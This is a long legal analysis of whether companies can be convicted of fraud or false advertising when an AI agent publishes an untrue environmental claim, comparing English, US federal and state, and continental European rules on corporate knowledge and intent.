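A manager who suspects something is wrong may prefer not to look. Courts call this wilful blindness, or sometimes "Nelsonian knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. The Singapore Court of Appeal regards it as a form of actual knowledge. English criminal courts take a similar view. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), Lord Bridge said that a court can find that a defendant knew something if he "deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious", or suspected the truth but did not ask because he did not want it confirmed.

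Wilful blindness could turn a case of recklessness into one of knowledge, but it requires more than a failure to check. If the detergent manager skipped the review because she was busy, she was not wilfully blind. It would be different if she had noticed that the adverts made surprisingly strong environmental claims and told the plant not to send her its energy figures.

Her suspicion would also have to be fairly specific. In *The Star Sea* (2001), a civil case about ship insurance, Lord Scott said such suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". The manager's general awareness that the agent sometimes invents things might be enough for recklessness but probably would not count as knowledge of the renewable-energy claim.

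### Leaving the claim up after a complaint

Suppose a customer then emails the manager to say that the factory does not run on 100% renewable energy. She reads the email, thinks the customer may be right and leaves the advert up because it is bringing in sales. She now knows that a particular claim might be untrue, which is all the knowledge the Fraud Act requires.

The company could argue that it had already made the statement before she knew. A similar argument worked in *Quoine*, where Boonen's email the next morning could not affect contracts that were already complete. An online advert is different, because new customers read it every day. In *DPP v Ray* (1973), a student ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, changed his mind after eating it and ran out when the waiter left the room. The House of Lords restored his conviction because, by sitting there, he had continued to represent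 that he would pay. An advert that stays on a company's website looks like a continuing representation too.

The courts have also convicted people for ignoring a danger they had created by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had started the fire and did nothing about it once he knew. That case was about damage to property, so it is a less direct precedent for a false advert, but the manager is in a similar position if she knows what the agent has started and can easily stop it.

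Customers' complaints are sometimes wrong, so if the manager asked the plant for the figure the same day and removed the advert when the answer arrived, it would be hard to call her reckless, let alone dishonest. Her later knowledge would not make the earlier sales fraudulent, so a prosecutor would have to limit the charge to the period after she read the complaint.

### Using an innocent instrument

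A person can commit a crime through somebody who is innocent. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave its nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a young child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder because the law treated the child as her innocent agent.

A prosecutor hardly needs this doctrine for an AI system, because the law can treat the system as a tool, like a printing press. Somebody who instructs an AI agent to lie to customers is as responsible for the lie as if she had typed it herself. But both approaches require a user with a guilty mind. The mother intended to kill, and the doctrine only made her responsible for what the child did. In the no-warning version of the detergent example, no user has a guilty mind.

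In the known-risk version, the manager may not count as the user. If she ran the agent and decided what it could publish, a court could reasonably treat her as the person making the statements. That would be hard to justify if the marketing director had launched the agent and the manager, who worked in another department, had only heard about its errors and could have asked someone to switch it off.

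The prosecutor could try to charge her with helping someone else commit the offence, but recklessness is not enough for this. A helper must normally know the essential facts and intend to assist or encourage the crime, and there must be a crime to assist. If the marketing director was unaware of the errors, there may not be one. Two managers with the same knowledge could therefore be in very different positions, and the company's liability under the senior manager rule would depend on which of them was running the agent.

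### Why dishonesty is harder to prove

Recklessness alone is not fraud. Under the Fraud Act, the prosecutor would have to prove that the manager knew the advert might be untrue and that she was dishonest. The first point is arguable because she knew that any of the agent's adverts might contain a made-up claim, although the company would say that she had to know about that particular advert.

A jury has to start with what she actually believed. She might say she thought the invented award was a one-off and nearly all the adverts were accurate, and that she expected the supplier's next update to fix the problem. The jury could believe all this and still decide she had taken an unreasonable risk. It would be much less likely to call her dishonest, because she did not want customers to believe anything false and did not think they were being misled.

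Parliament has sometimes treated recklessness and dishonesty separately. Pinsent Masons' *Misleading statements offence*, a guide to the law as it stood in 2010, explains that the offence then in force covered people who recklessly made misleading statements "whether they are dishonest or not". According to the official notes to the Financial Services Act 2012, section 89 largely restates that offence. Section 89 requires dishonesty only when the charge is concealing facts.

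The manager's motive could change the jury's view. Suppose a sales report had shown her that adverts with invented awards sold twice as much as accurate ones, and she had cancelled a planned review for that reason. She would still not have known about the renewable-energy claim, but she would have been relying on false claims to sell the product, which many ordinary people would call dishonest.

The manager's knowledge that some adverts were misleading would also help to prove that she intended to gain by the false statements. The House of Lords confirmed in the murder case *R v Woollin* (1998) that a jury can sometimes find intent where a result was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. If the manager knew that the agent was publishing thousands of adverts and that about one in fifty was misleading, she knew that the company was almost certain to make some of its money from false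 claims. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument for fraud, because the prosecutor has to prove an intention to gain by making a particular representation, and the manager did not know about this one.

### The evidence that would decide the case

All these arguments depend on what particular people knew and when. Enyo Law advises anyone in a dispute about AI to consider preserving audit logs, test documentation and model cards, which are developers' descriptions of what a model can and cannot do. Its advice is for civil cases, but investigators would want the same material. Freeths' *Don't take AI's word for it* reports that courts are now ordering parties to disclose their AI chat logs, and that one High Court judgment set out the transcripts in full.

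Test results would show how often the agent invented claims, but a prosecutor would also have to prove who had read the results. A report the manager never opened provides little evidence of her state of mind, unless she left it unopened because she suspected what was in it. Clean results would help her, particularly if the test was large and recent.

The most important document in the known-risk version would probably be a message about the invented award. If a colleague had written "it's making things up again", the manager would struggle to claim she thought it was a single mistake. Her reply would also matter. A general warning in the supplier's terms, which she may never have read, would be much weaker evidence.

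The tuning targets could be ambiguous, since a target based only on sales proves little about a guilty mind. But if an engineer had proposed penalising the agent for unsupported claims and the manager had refused because it would reduce sales, a jury could infer that the manager understood the risk and put sales first.

Complaint logs would help establish when somebody first knew that the claim might be false. In the detergent example, however, the AI agent also answers customers' questions. If a customer complained through the website, the agent may have apologised and closed the conversation without telling anyone. The log would then prove that the company had received the complaint, but not that any person had read it.

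## Does the American rule of employer liability reach further?

An English prosecutor who proves that the detergent manager committed fraud must still prove that she was senior enough for the company to be guilty too. American federal law has no such seniority requirement. Under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty of an offence that any employee or other agent commits within the scope of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. The rule covers much more junior staff than the English rules do, but like them it requires somebody to have committed an offence.

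### Cheap sugar for Detroit

The rule entered federal criminal law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Railroads had to publish their freight rates and charge everyone the same. For most of the summer of 1904, the published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. The railroad's traffic managers privately agreed to refund five cents of that to W. H. Edgar & Son, a Detroit dealer that might otherwise have shipped by water. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000.

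The Elkins Act of 1903 expressly treated the acts of a railroad's agents as the railroad's own. The company argued that Congress had no power to do this, because neither the board nor the shareholders had authorised a crime and a fine would fall on shareholders who had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed. Civil courts already made companies pay for their agents' wrongs, even when the agent had disobeyed orders, and the Justices thought criminal liability went "only a step farther". They saw no good reason why a company should not answer for its agents' "knowledge and purposes" as well as their acts.

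Their reasons were largely practical. Railroads kept the business that rebates brought in, and laws that punished only individuals had failed to stop the practice.

The decision concerned one statute with its own attribution clause. According to Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, lower courts then applied the same approach to other federal crimes, whether or not Congress had written such a clause, and the Supreme Court had accepted this by 1943. Courts have also relaxed the benefit requirement. Thomas explains that it is now enough that the company could have benefited from the crime, even if it didn't. In one of his examples, *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*, a company was guilty even though its employee had taken the money for the scheme from the company.

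Under this rule, a court would probably have convicted St Regis of its technical manager's lies about pollution, and the three or four layers of managers above him would have been irrelevant. The detergent company would also be guilty of fraud when its junior copywriter knowingly writes a false figure to meet a sales target. Unlike the UK offence of failure to prevent fraud, the American rule has no defence for a company with reasonable procedures.

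### Orders to stay out of a boycott

A company cannot avoid liability just by telling its employees to obey the law. Judge Browning explained why in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), although the company appealing was Western International Hotels. Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. They asked hotel suppliers to give the association 1% of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid and buy less from those who did not. The agreement broke the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law.

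Western's hotel manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the hotel's purchasing agent to take no part. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway, out of "anger and personal pique". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the company's conviction. Judge Browning reasoned that employees under pressure to make profits are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law very seriously, so a company has to enforce its instructions "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

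The jury had acquitted the hotel manager, but this did not affect the company's guilt. A prosecutor can convict a company without convicting any individual. The purchasing agent had still done what the law forbade, and he knew what he was doing.

*Hilton Hotels* is a less direct precedent for fraud because most Sherman Act offences do not require specific intent, and Browning acknowledged that courts more readily impose liability for an agent's acts under such statutes. But Thomas treats the point about instructions as part of the general federal rule, and regards a company's efforts to prevent the crime as legally irrelevant. Those efforts still matter a great deal in practice. Federal prosecutors have published detailed guidelines since the late 1990s on when to bring charges, so a company with a serious compliance programme may avoid a prosecution it would have lost.

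### The narrower rule in most states

State prosecutors often have to show that somebody senior was involved. Most states have adopted the Model Penal Code's approach, according to Thomas. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. For most serious offences under the Code, a company is guilty only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or somebody with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly represent the company's policy.

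This is close to the UK's senior manager rule. The marketing director's fraud would probably make the detergent company guilty, but the copywriter's would not unless somebody like the marketing director knew about the lies or recklessly let them continue.

Reckless toleration under the Code requires a manager to tolerate an offence, and an AI agent cannot commit one. In the known-risk version, the manager let the agent carry on after it had invented an award. If she was merely reckless and the fraud offence charged required intent, nobody had committed that offence.

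The Code has a wider rule, covering the conduct of any agent, for minor offences and for statutes that the legislature plainly aimed at companies. Under this rule, the company normally has a defence if the manager responsible for the area took proper care to prevent the offence.

### Can an AI agent take the employee's place?

If courts start to hold companies liable for their AI agents, Just Security expects them to ask whether the AI acted within the scope of its "employment" and to benefit the company. The detergent company would struggle to dispute either point. It used the AI agent to write adverts, and it stood to benefit because the false claim sold more detergent. Even if the company had configured the agent never to make unsupported environmental claims, a court that followed *Hilton Hotels* would give that instruction no more weight than the warnings to the purchasing agent.

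On a stricter reading, the employee must have meant to benefit the employer, which is hard to apply to software. But courts now look mainly at whether the employer could have benefited, so a prosecution would be more likely to fail on other grounds.

One of those grounds is that software is neither an employee nor an agent in law. The American Law Institute also publishes the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of agency law that judges often consult. It requires an agent to be a person, and a computer program cannot be an agent. Its commentary treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for any other faulty tool.

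The Restatement does not bind courts, and it was written with the programs of twenty years ago in mind. But according to Just Security, no known American case recognises an AI system as a person, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule it out. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) adds that federal criminal law depends on a legal person whom a prosecutor can charge.

A prosecutor might argue that if the AI agent is only a tool, whatever it publishes is the company's own act, so there is no need to call it an employee. The legal scholar Anat Lior, whom Just Security cites, makes a similar argument for civil claims. The prosecutor's argument would show that the company made the false statement, but not that it had a guilty mind, since a company can publish something with a tool without knowing what the tool has produced.

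Even if Congress gave AI agents the legal status of employees, their lack of a mental state would remain a problem. Under *New York Central*, a company answers for the knowledge and purposes of its agents, and an AI agent has none that criminal law recognises. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argued on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2019 that *respondeat superior* cannot apply to algorithms because they are not employees and have no mental states of their own. The doctrine can still apply to a company's human employees. An employee who designs a system to break the law makes the company guilty, and a reckless designer may do so if the offence requires only recklessness.

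In the known-risk version, the American rule would help the prosecutor. In the federal courts that accept reckless indifference for wire fraud, the prosecutor could rely on the manager's state of mind without proving that she was senior. The parties would dispute whether knowing of one invented award amounted to indifference about the rest of the adverts. In the no-warning version, a federal prosecutor is no better off than an English one, because no employee of any rank is guilty.

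Oddly, the rule can therefore treat two companies differently for publishing the same false sentence. A company is guilty if a dishonest copywriter wrote the sentence, even if the company had trained her well and forbidden her to lie, but it may be innocent if software wrote it, even if nobody supervised the software. Diamantis worries that this gives companies a reason to automate before their systems are ready, and he would treat a company the same way whether employees or algorithms did the work.

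In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Just Security takes this as a sign that the department is unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent. Galeotti was talking about developers of cryptocurrency software that other people misuse, so his remarks are less reassuring for a company whose own software misleads its customers. He also described the law as "technology neutral".

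A fraud charge can involve AI without raising any problem about intent when a person, rather than the AI, is accused of making the false statements. In April 2025, for example, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They allege that he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

### Thirty-one bundles of cash

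*Respondeat superior* normally requires one employee who satisfies every element of the offence. Thomas considers this a worse defect than the rule's harshness, because prosecutors can decline to bring a harsh case but cannot bring one that the rule does not cover. The rule does not cover the split-knowledge version, because neither the engineer nor the marketing colleague knew that the adverts were false.

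Some American courts have allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Lawyers call this collective knowledge, and its best-known source is Judge Bownes's opinion in a criminal appeal, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987).

Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller at one of the bank's branches two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single bundle of cash worth more than that. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it wilfully failed to report, meaning that it knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to break the law.

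The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court for the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary". Bownes reasoned that large companies divide their operations, and the knowledge that goes with them, into small parts, so a company should not be able to plead ignorance because no single employee knew every part.

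On that approach, the detergent company knew that its advert was false. The bank's jury was combining parts of a legal requirement rather than facts about a factory and an advert, but the reasoning seems to cover both.

To convict the bank, the jury had to find wilfulness as well as knowledge. It could do so if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank, as an organisation, had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. On the second route, the judge told the jury to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff of the law, check that they complied and carry out its own policies. He did not invite the jury to find wilfulness by adding up several employees' innocent intentions.

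The prosecution had evidence for both routes. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that one of McDonough's withdrawals was reportable and deliberately did not report it because he was "a good customer". Employees had speculated that he was a bookmaker. An internal memo concluded that whoever managed the branch must have known that "something strange was going on".

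The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted Murphy and another head teller of helping the bank to break the law. The case is an uncertain example of a company with a guilty mind and no guilty human, because we cannot tell from the verdict why the jury convicted the bank. The jury may have accepted that Murphy deliberately left one report unfiled and still had a doubt about the separate charge against her, or it may have convicted the bank for organisational indifference.

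The indifference argument fits the detergent case less well than it fitted the bank's. The bank's offence was failing to carry out a duty, and a company can show contempt for a duty by ignoring it. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and a company that does not check its adverts has not necessarily set out to deceive anyone. A prosecutor might still argue indifference because the company let software publish for weeks without comparing a single advert with its own records, but in the no-warning version it had at least tested the system before launch.

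### "Scraps of 'innocent' knowledge"

Other courts have been much less willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a jury instruction very like the one in *Bank of New England*. The case was a civil one under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment.

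The company, known as SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the recycling of radioactively contaminated materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any that arose. It was also working for companies involved in such recycling, and one of its vice-presidents sat on the board of a trade association that lobbied on the same subject. The government argued that SAIC's invoices were false because the company had not disclosed these conflicts.

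The trial judge told the jury to treat what all the employees knew as a single "collective pool". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found against the company. Gibson Dunn (2011), the law firm that represented SAIC, puts the award at $6.49 million.

The D.C. Circuit set aside that award and sent the False Claims Act claims back for a new trial. Under the Act, a company acts knowingly if it actually knows that a claim is false, deliberately avoids learning the truth or recklessly disregards it. Honest mistakes and ordinary negligence are not enough. The court objected that the instruction would let a jury find SAIC liable even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. It adopted another court's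 warning against proving a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

The judges distinguished *Bank of New England* on two grounds, without holding that it was wrong. The wrongful intent in that case depended on specific employees, and the False Claims Act already deals with companies that keep their employees uninformed. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard without combining what different employees knew.

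That second point could matter to the detergent company if it sold to the government under a contract that required renewable energy. A prosecutor or government lawyer could ask why the plant's energy figures never reached the people or software responsible for marketing. The company would be in serious trouble if it had kept the figures from them to avoid awkward facts, but it might only have been negligent if it had never thought about the matter.

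Intent is the bigger obstacle to a fraud charge. In a civil claim against Air France, the D.C. Circuit held that several employees' negligent acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent. It later said, in a 2009 civil racketeering case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, that it was "dubious of the legal soundness" of collective intent.

There is good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently. Together, the engineer's fact and the marketing colleague's fact show that the advert is false. But combining their intentions does not give the company a plan to deceive its customers, because the engineer wanted to run the plant and the colleague wanted to sell detergent.

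Courts have become less receptive even to the narrower idea of collective knowledge. Thomas reports that a few years after *Bank of New England*, the full First Circuit denied having created such a doctrine. Several other appeals courts have since rejected it in passing, and only a handful of trial courts have entertained it recently. A prosecutor who relied on it in the split-knowledge version would take a considerable risk and would still have to prove intent.

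### A million cars that nobody made

A court can also infer that somebody in a company must have known the truth, even if nobody can say who. This idea comes up mostly in civil securities fraud cases, where shareholders must show that the company acted with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, some form of recklessness. Under a 1995 statute, their complaint must state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter before the case can proceed.

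Judge Posner considered what this requires in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), where shareholders accused a telecoms equipment maker of misleading them about its business. The Chicago appeals court was considering the case for the second time, after the Supreme Court had rejected its first reading of the "strong inference" standard the year before (Georgiou and Daley, 2008).

Posner imagined that General Motors had announced sales of one million SUVs in 2006 when it had actually sold none. Even if shareholders had no idea who made up the number, they could argue for a strong inference of corporate scienter, because such a dramatic announcement would have had the approval of officials who knew enough about the company to see that the number was false.

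The D&O Diary's *Tellabs 7th Circuit Redux* (2008) describes this as a broad concept of "collective scienter". The label is a little misleading, because at least one official at the imaginary General Motors knew that the announcement was false, even though the shareholders cannot name them. The hypothetical therefore does not combine the states of mind of several innocent people. Posner was wary of inferring a collective intent to deceive, pointing out that somebody low in a company might make an honest mistake, which an executive then repeats without catching it. The detergent case is similar, except that software makes the mistake and no executive reads the result.

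The inference depends on people having approved the statement. When a company's announcements pass through several layers of staff, a wilder falsehood makes it more likely that somebody knew. The opposite may be true of a company that lets an AI agent publish without review. In that case, a claim that no sane employee would have approved is a sign that no employee saw it, because language models sometimes invent things that are wildly wrong. The detergent claim is also much less dramatic than the one about General Motors. Plenty of employees could read "made with 100% renewable energy" without realizing it was false.

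The argument would be stronger if the claim had spread beyond the agent's adverts, for example by appearing on the packaging and in the chief executive's presentations for six months. People would then have had to approve it, and some of them would probably have known roughly how the factory got its energy.

A criminal prosecutor would still have to show much more than the shareholders in *Makor* did. To avoid dismissal, they needed only an inference of fraud at least as convincing as any innocent explanation, whereas a criminal jury has to be sure. If the AI agent's records suggest that it invented the sentence, an equally plausible theory that an unnamed manager was dishonest will not be enough to convict.

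Even in civil cases, courts may require a link between the employees who knew the truth and the people who made the statement. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), shareholders alleged that a company had overstated how well its surgical gowns protected hospital staff. Some employees knew that the gowns had failed tests, but the federal appeals court in New York refused to attribute scienter to the company because the complaint did not adequately connect what they knew with the people behind the company's statements.

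The detergent engineer is in much the same position as those employees. An email from her giving the marketing department the 40% figure could provide the missing link between her knowledge and the advert, if somebody in marketing had read it and then left the advert up.

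## Do civil-law countries require a guilty human?

English and American prosecutors both need a guilty human before they can convict a company of fraud, although American law allows that person to be far more junior. Most of continental Europe follows the civil-law tradition, in which legislatures set out the main rules in codes and judges' decisions carry less formal weight. ("Civil law" in this sense has nothing to do with civil claims for compensation.)

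These countries differ a lot in what a prosecutor must prove about a human. In France, a representative of the company must have committed the offence. Italy, Spain and Switzerland can punish a company even if nobody knows who the offender was. Dutch courts can sometimes find intent in a company's policy or working practices. German authorities can fine a company if its managers failed to supervise the business.

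### Can a company commit false advertising?

These rules would help against the detergent company only if companies can be liable for false advertising. EU law bans misleading commercial practices in every member state but lets national governments choose the penalties, so some countries rely on criminal law and others mainly on administrative fines. Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own statute.

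| Country | Offence closest to the detergent advert | Can a company be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Misleading commercial practices (Consumer Code) | Yes |
| Italy | Fraud in trade (Penal Code, article 515) | Yes, but not for misleading advertising alone |
| Spain | False advertising (Penal Code, article 282) | Yes |
| Switzerland | Intentional misleading statements about goods (Unfair Competition Act) | Yes, under the narrower half of the corporate liability rule |
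| Netherlands | Deceiving the public to win or keep business (Penal Code, article 328bis) | Yes |
| Germany | Deliberately misleading advertising (Unfair Competition Act, section 16) | No conviction is possible, but the company can face a fine |

French law singles out green claims by letting a court set the fine at up to 80% of what the company spent on a misleading practice that relied on them. Spanish law covers only false advertising that could cause serious and obvious harm to consumers. Paying slightly too much for detergent does little harm to any one shopper, though a prosecutor could point to the number of shoppers affected.

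Italy is the most awkward case because companies there are liable only for offences on a closed list, which does not include misleading advertising. The competition authority normally deals with that instead. Fraud in trade is on the list, but it means giving a buyer goods that differ in origin, quality or quantity from what the seller declared. A prosecutor would therefore have to argue that the energy used to make a detergent is part of its quality.

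Since January 2025, the Swiss Unfair Competition Act has expressly covered climate claims that a company cannot support with objective and verifiable evidence. Breaches of the Act can reach the criminal courts. For example, Omnilex's *Telephone marketing and expired customer relationship under UWG* reproduces a Federal Supreme Court judgment on an appeal against convictions for telephone marketing.

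All these offences require intent, except in France. But intent is broader in most civil-law countries than in England, because it usually includes *dolus eventualis*, where a person realises that something may well happen and accepts it. The manager in the known-risk version might therefore have acted intentionally under Spanish or Swiss law, although an English court would call her reckless at most. In the no-warning version, nobody accepted the possibility of a false claim, because nobody had thought of it.

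### France: an organ or representative

Article 121-2 of the French Penal Code makes companies liable for offences "committed on their account by their organs or representatives" (translation quoted in *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*). An organ is a person or body with formal power to run the company, such as the chief executive or the board. A representative can be an employee to whom the organs have delegated responsibility for part of the business, with the authority and resources to carry it out. A marketing director might qualify as a representative, but the plant engineer in the split-knowledge version would not.

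French courts have changed position on whether prosecutors must identify the organ or representative responsible for the offence. In 2006 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld a company's conviction over a death at work, reasoning that only its organs or representatives could have committed the offence. Since 2011 it has usually required the trial court to identify the person. This stricter approach is close to the English identification doctrine, though delegation widens the class of people whose offences can make the company liable.

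The detergent advert should meet the requirement that the offence be committed "on their account". French courts have limited that phrase to offences meant to benefit the company, whether or not the company actually benefits.

The French Penal Code requires intent for offences as serious as misleading advertising unless a statute provides otherwise. Yet the courts allowed convictions for misleading advertising when the advertiser had merely been careless. The law is less settled for misleading commercial practices, the offence that replaced it in 2008. Even if the newer offence requires intent, French courts seem fairly ready to infer it from a business's failure to check what it was telling customers.

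If carelessness is enough, the no-warning version could lead to a conviction in France. The prosecutor would argue that the managing director, or a marketing director with delegated powers, let software advertise for weeks without comparing its claims with the company's own records. The company would cite its pre-launch tests in its defence.

The conviction would still depend on a human offender, because the director would be the one who was careless and the company would be liable because of the director's position. The outcome would be much the same as under the UK's strict liability offence, but a French prosecutor would have to prove that a director did not take care, while in the UK the company has to prove that it did. A charge of ordinary fraud would fail in France, as it would in England, because fraud requires an intention to deceive.

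### Italy and Spain: an offender nobody can name

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes companies liable for listed offences that their managers, or people working under them, commit in the company's interest or to its advantage. The decree calls this liability administrative, but criminal courts decide the cases. Under article 8, the company remains liable even if the court has not identified the offender.

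The Italian government explained the reason for article 8 in the report that accompanied the decree. An offence may clearly have come from the top of a company without enough evidence to show which director was responsible. If the company then escaped liability, companies would have an incentive to keep their management structure confusing.

Article 31 ter of the Spanish Penal Code similarly allows a court to hold a company liable once it finds that an offence took place and that somebody in one of the relevant positions must have committed it. The court does not need to know who that person was, and the company can be liable even if prosecutors could not bring a case against them.

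Suppose that, in the detergent example, five marketing managers share one login for the AI agent. All five read and acknowledge a report from the plant giving the 40% figure. An hour later, somebody uses the login to instruct the agent to advertise the detergent as made with 100% renewable energy, and each manager blames the other four. Whoever typed the instruction knew the claim was false. An Italian or Spanish court could find that one of the five had deceived customers without deciding which one, and could hold the company liable if the other conditions were met. The strict English approach to identification would make the same case much harder.

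In the no-warning version, a complete investigation, with access to every message and truthful answers from every employee, would find that nobody, including the marketing managers, intended to publish a false claim. There would be no offender to identify. Article 8 and article 31 ter do not require the prosecutor to name the person who committed the offence, but both still require that an offence was committed.

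Italian and Spanish law both let a company escape liability if it had an effective programme for preventing the kind of offence in question. As with the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, that defence matters only once there is an offence.

### What Italy's AI law changes

Italy's general law on AI, Law 132 of 2025, took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 24 required the government to issue more detailed rules by decree within twelve months. The decrees must clarify how courts should attribute offences involving AI, both to individuals under criminal law and to companies under Decree 231. The law itself does not make companies liable for everything their AI systems do.

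The law requires the rules to take account of how much control the person who acted actually had over the AI system. This is a sensible protection for a person accused of a crime, because a junior employee who starts a system she cannot inspect or adjust should not answer for everything it writes.

The effect on companies is less clear. If a company's liability still depends on an offence by an individual, a test of actual control could widen the gap. The detergent company gave up almost all day-to-day control over its adverts, so each employee could argue that they did not actually control the system. A decree could avoid this by treating the decision to give up control as the company's own failure, but it would have to do so explicitly.

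Article 24 also calls for new offences of failing, intentionally or carelessly, to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems. These offences are for omissions that create a real danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security, so they would not cover a false claim about detergent.

Some parts of the law applied without waiting for a decree. For example, it increased the penalties for market manipulation using AI, an offence for which companies can be liable under Decree 231. A prosecutor must still prove that a person manipulated the market, so the change doesn't address cases in which no person is guilty.

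### Switzerland: the bank counter and the gemstone

Switzerland has the clearest ruling on the difference between an unknown offender and no offender. Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, in force since 2003, makes companies liable in two situations, each with a maximum fine of 5 million francs.

Article 102(1) covers any felony or misdemeanour committed in the course of the company's business. In droit-bilingue.ch's translation of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, the company is liable if its "inadequate organisation" makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a particular person. The marketing department's shared login is a good example. Article 102(2) applies to a short list of serious offences, including money laundering and bribery. For those, a company can be liable alongside the individual if it failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent the offence. False advertising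 is not on the list, so a prosecutor in the detergent case would have to use article 102(1).

The leading case, BGE 142 IV 333, concerned the listed offence of money laundering. It is usually called PostFinance, after Swiss Post's financial services business. In early February 2005, a company's account with Swiss Post received about €5 million from a fraud. The company's director soon withdrew 4.6 million francs in cash, falsely claiming he needed it to buy a gemstone.

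The chief cashier contacted a compliance officer, who approved the payment, and then helped prepare the money. According to Bär & Karrer's *Criminal Liability of Corporations Requires Actual Proof of an Underlying Offence* (2016), prosecutors dropped their case against the cashier because he lacked intent, and they never investigated the compliance officer. They charged Swiss Post itself with failing to take the measures needed to prevent money laundering. A trial court convicted it in April 2011 and fined it 250,000 francs, but an appeal court acquitted it in November 2015.

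The prosecutor took the case to the Federal Supreme Court. Paying out the cash had broken the paper trail, which satisfied the physical part of the offence. Money laundering also requires a person to have known, or had reason to assume, that the money came from a serious crime. The prosecutor argued that it was enough to attribute both parts to Swiss Post, even if no individual met the mental requirement.

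The court rejected this argument in October 2016. Article 102(2) applies "independently of the criminal liability of natural persons", but Lenz & Staehelin's *Leading case on the criminal liability of corporations for money laundering* (2016) explains that this means only that nobody has to find or punish the individual. One or more people, possibly unknown, must still have acted with the required state of mind. The judges refused to attribute that state of mind to a "generic natural person". They thought the prosecutor's reading would create strict liability, which the legislature had expressly wanted to avoid.

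I think the court read article 102 correctly, whatever one thinks of the result. The article requires the commission of a felony or misdemeanour, and an act without the necessary mental element is neither. There were reasonable arguments for the prosecutor's position, though. One purpose of the article was to deal with what the Swiss called "organised irresponsibility", where responsibilities are so scattered that no one can be legally blamed. Some scholars had also argued that a company should be liable when different employees each supplied part of an offence.

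The ruling settles both the no-warning and split-knowledge versions. Lenz & Staehelin note that at least one employee must actually have had the knowledge needed to establish guilt, and that it is not enough for the information to be available somewhere in the company. The engineer's 40% and the marketing colleague's familiarity with the adverts would therefore not be combined into a guilty mind in Switzerland. In *Bank of New England*, by contrast, the jury could combine what different employees knew.

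A company's disregard for its duties does not prove that anyone in it had criminal intent either. Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Clarifies That AMLA Breaches Do Not Per Se* describes a later case about a man accused of opening accounts and moving money that came from bribes. The prosecution argued that he had broken anti-money-laundering rules so often that he must at least have accepted the possibility of a crime. The court held that repeated breaches could not replace proof of what he knew or accepted. By the same reasoning, proof that a detergent manager had skipped every recommended check on an AI agent would not show that she had accepted the risk of false claims, though it would make her denials less believable.

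Swiss law has a simpler rule for small fines, to which the Unfair Competition Act also refers. Under article 7 of the federal act on administrative criminal law, a company can be made to pay an individual's fine when finding the individual would take a disproportionate amount of work. University of Bern's *Vernehmlassung VStrR* (2024) points out that this rule does not require organisational fault, because the company is not being punished. But a fine is due only if the individual was guilty, and, as under article 102, the mental element can hardly be proved in somebody unknown.

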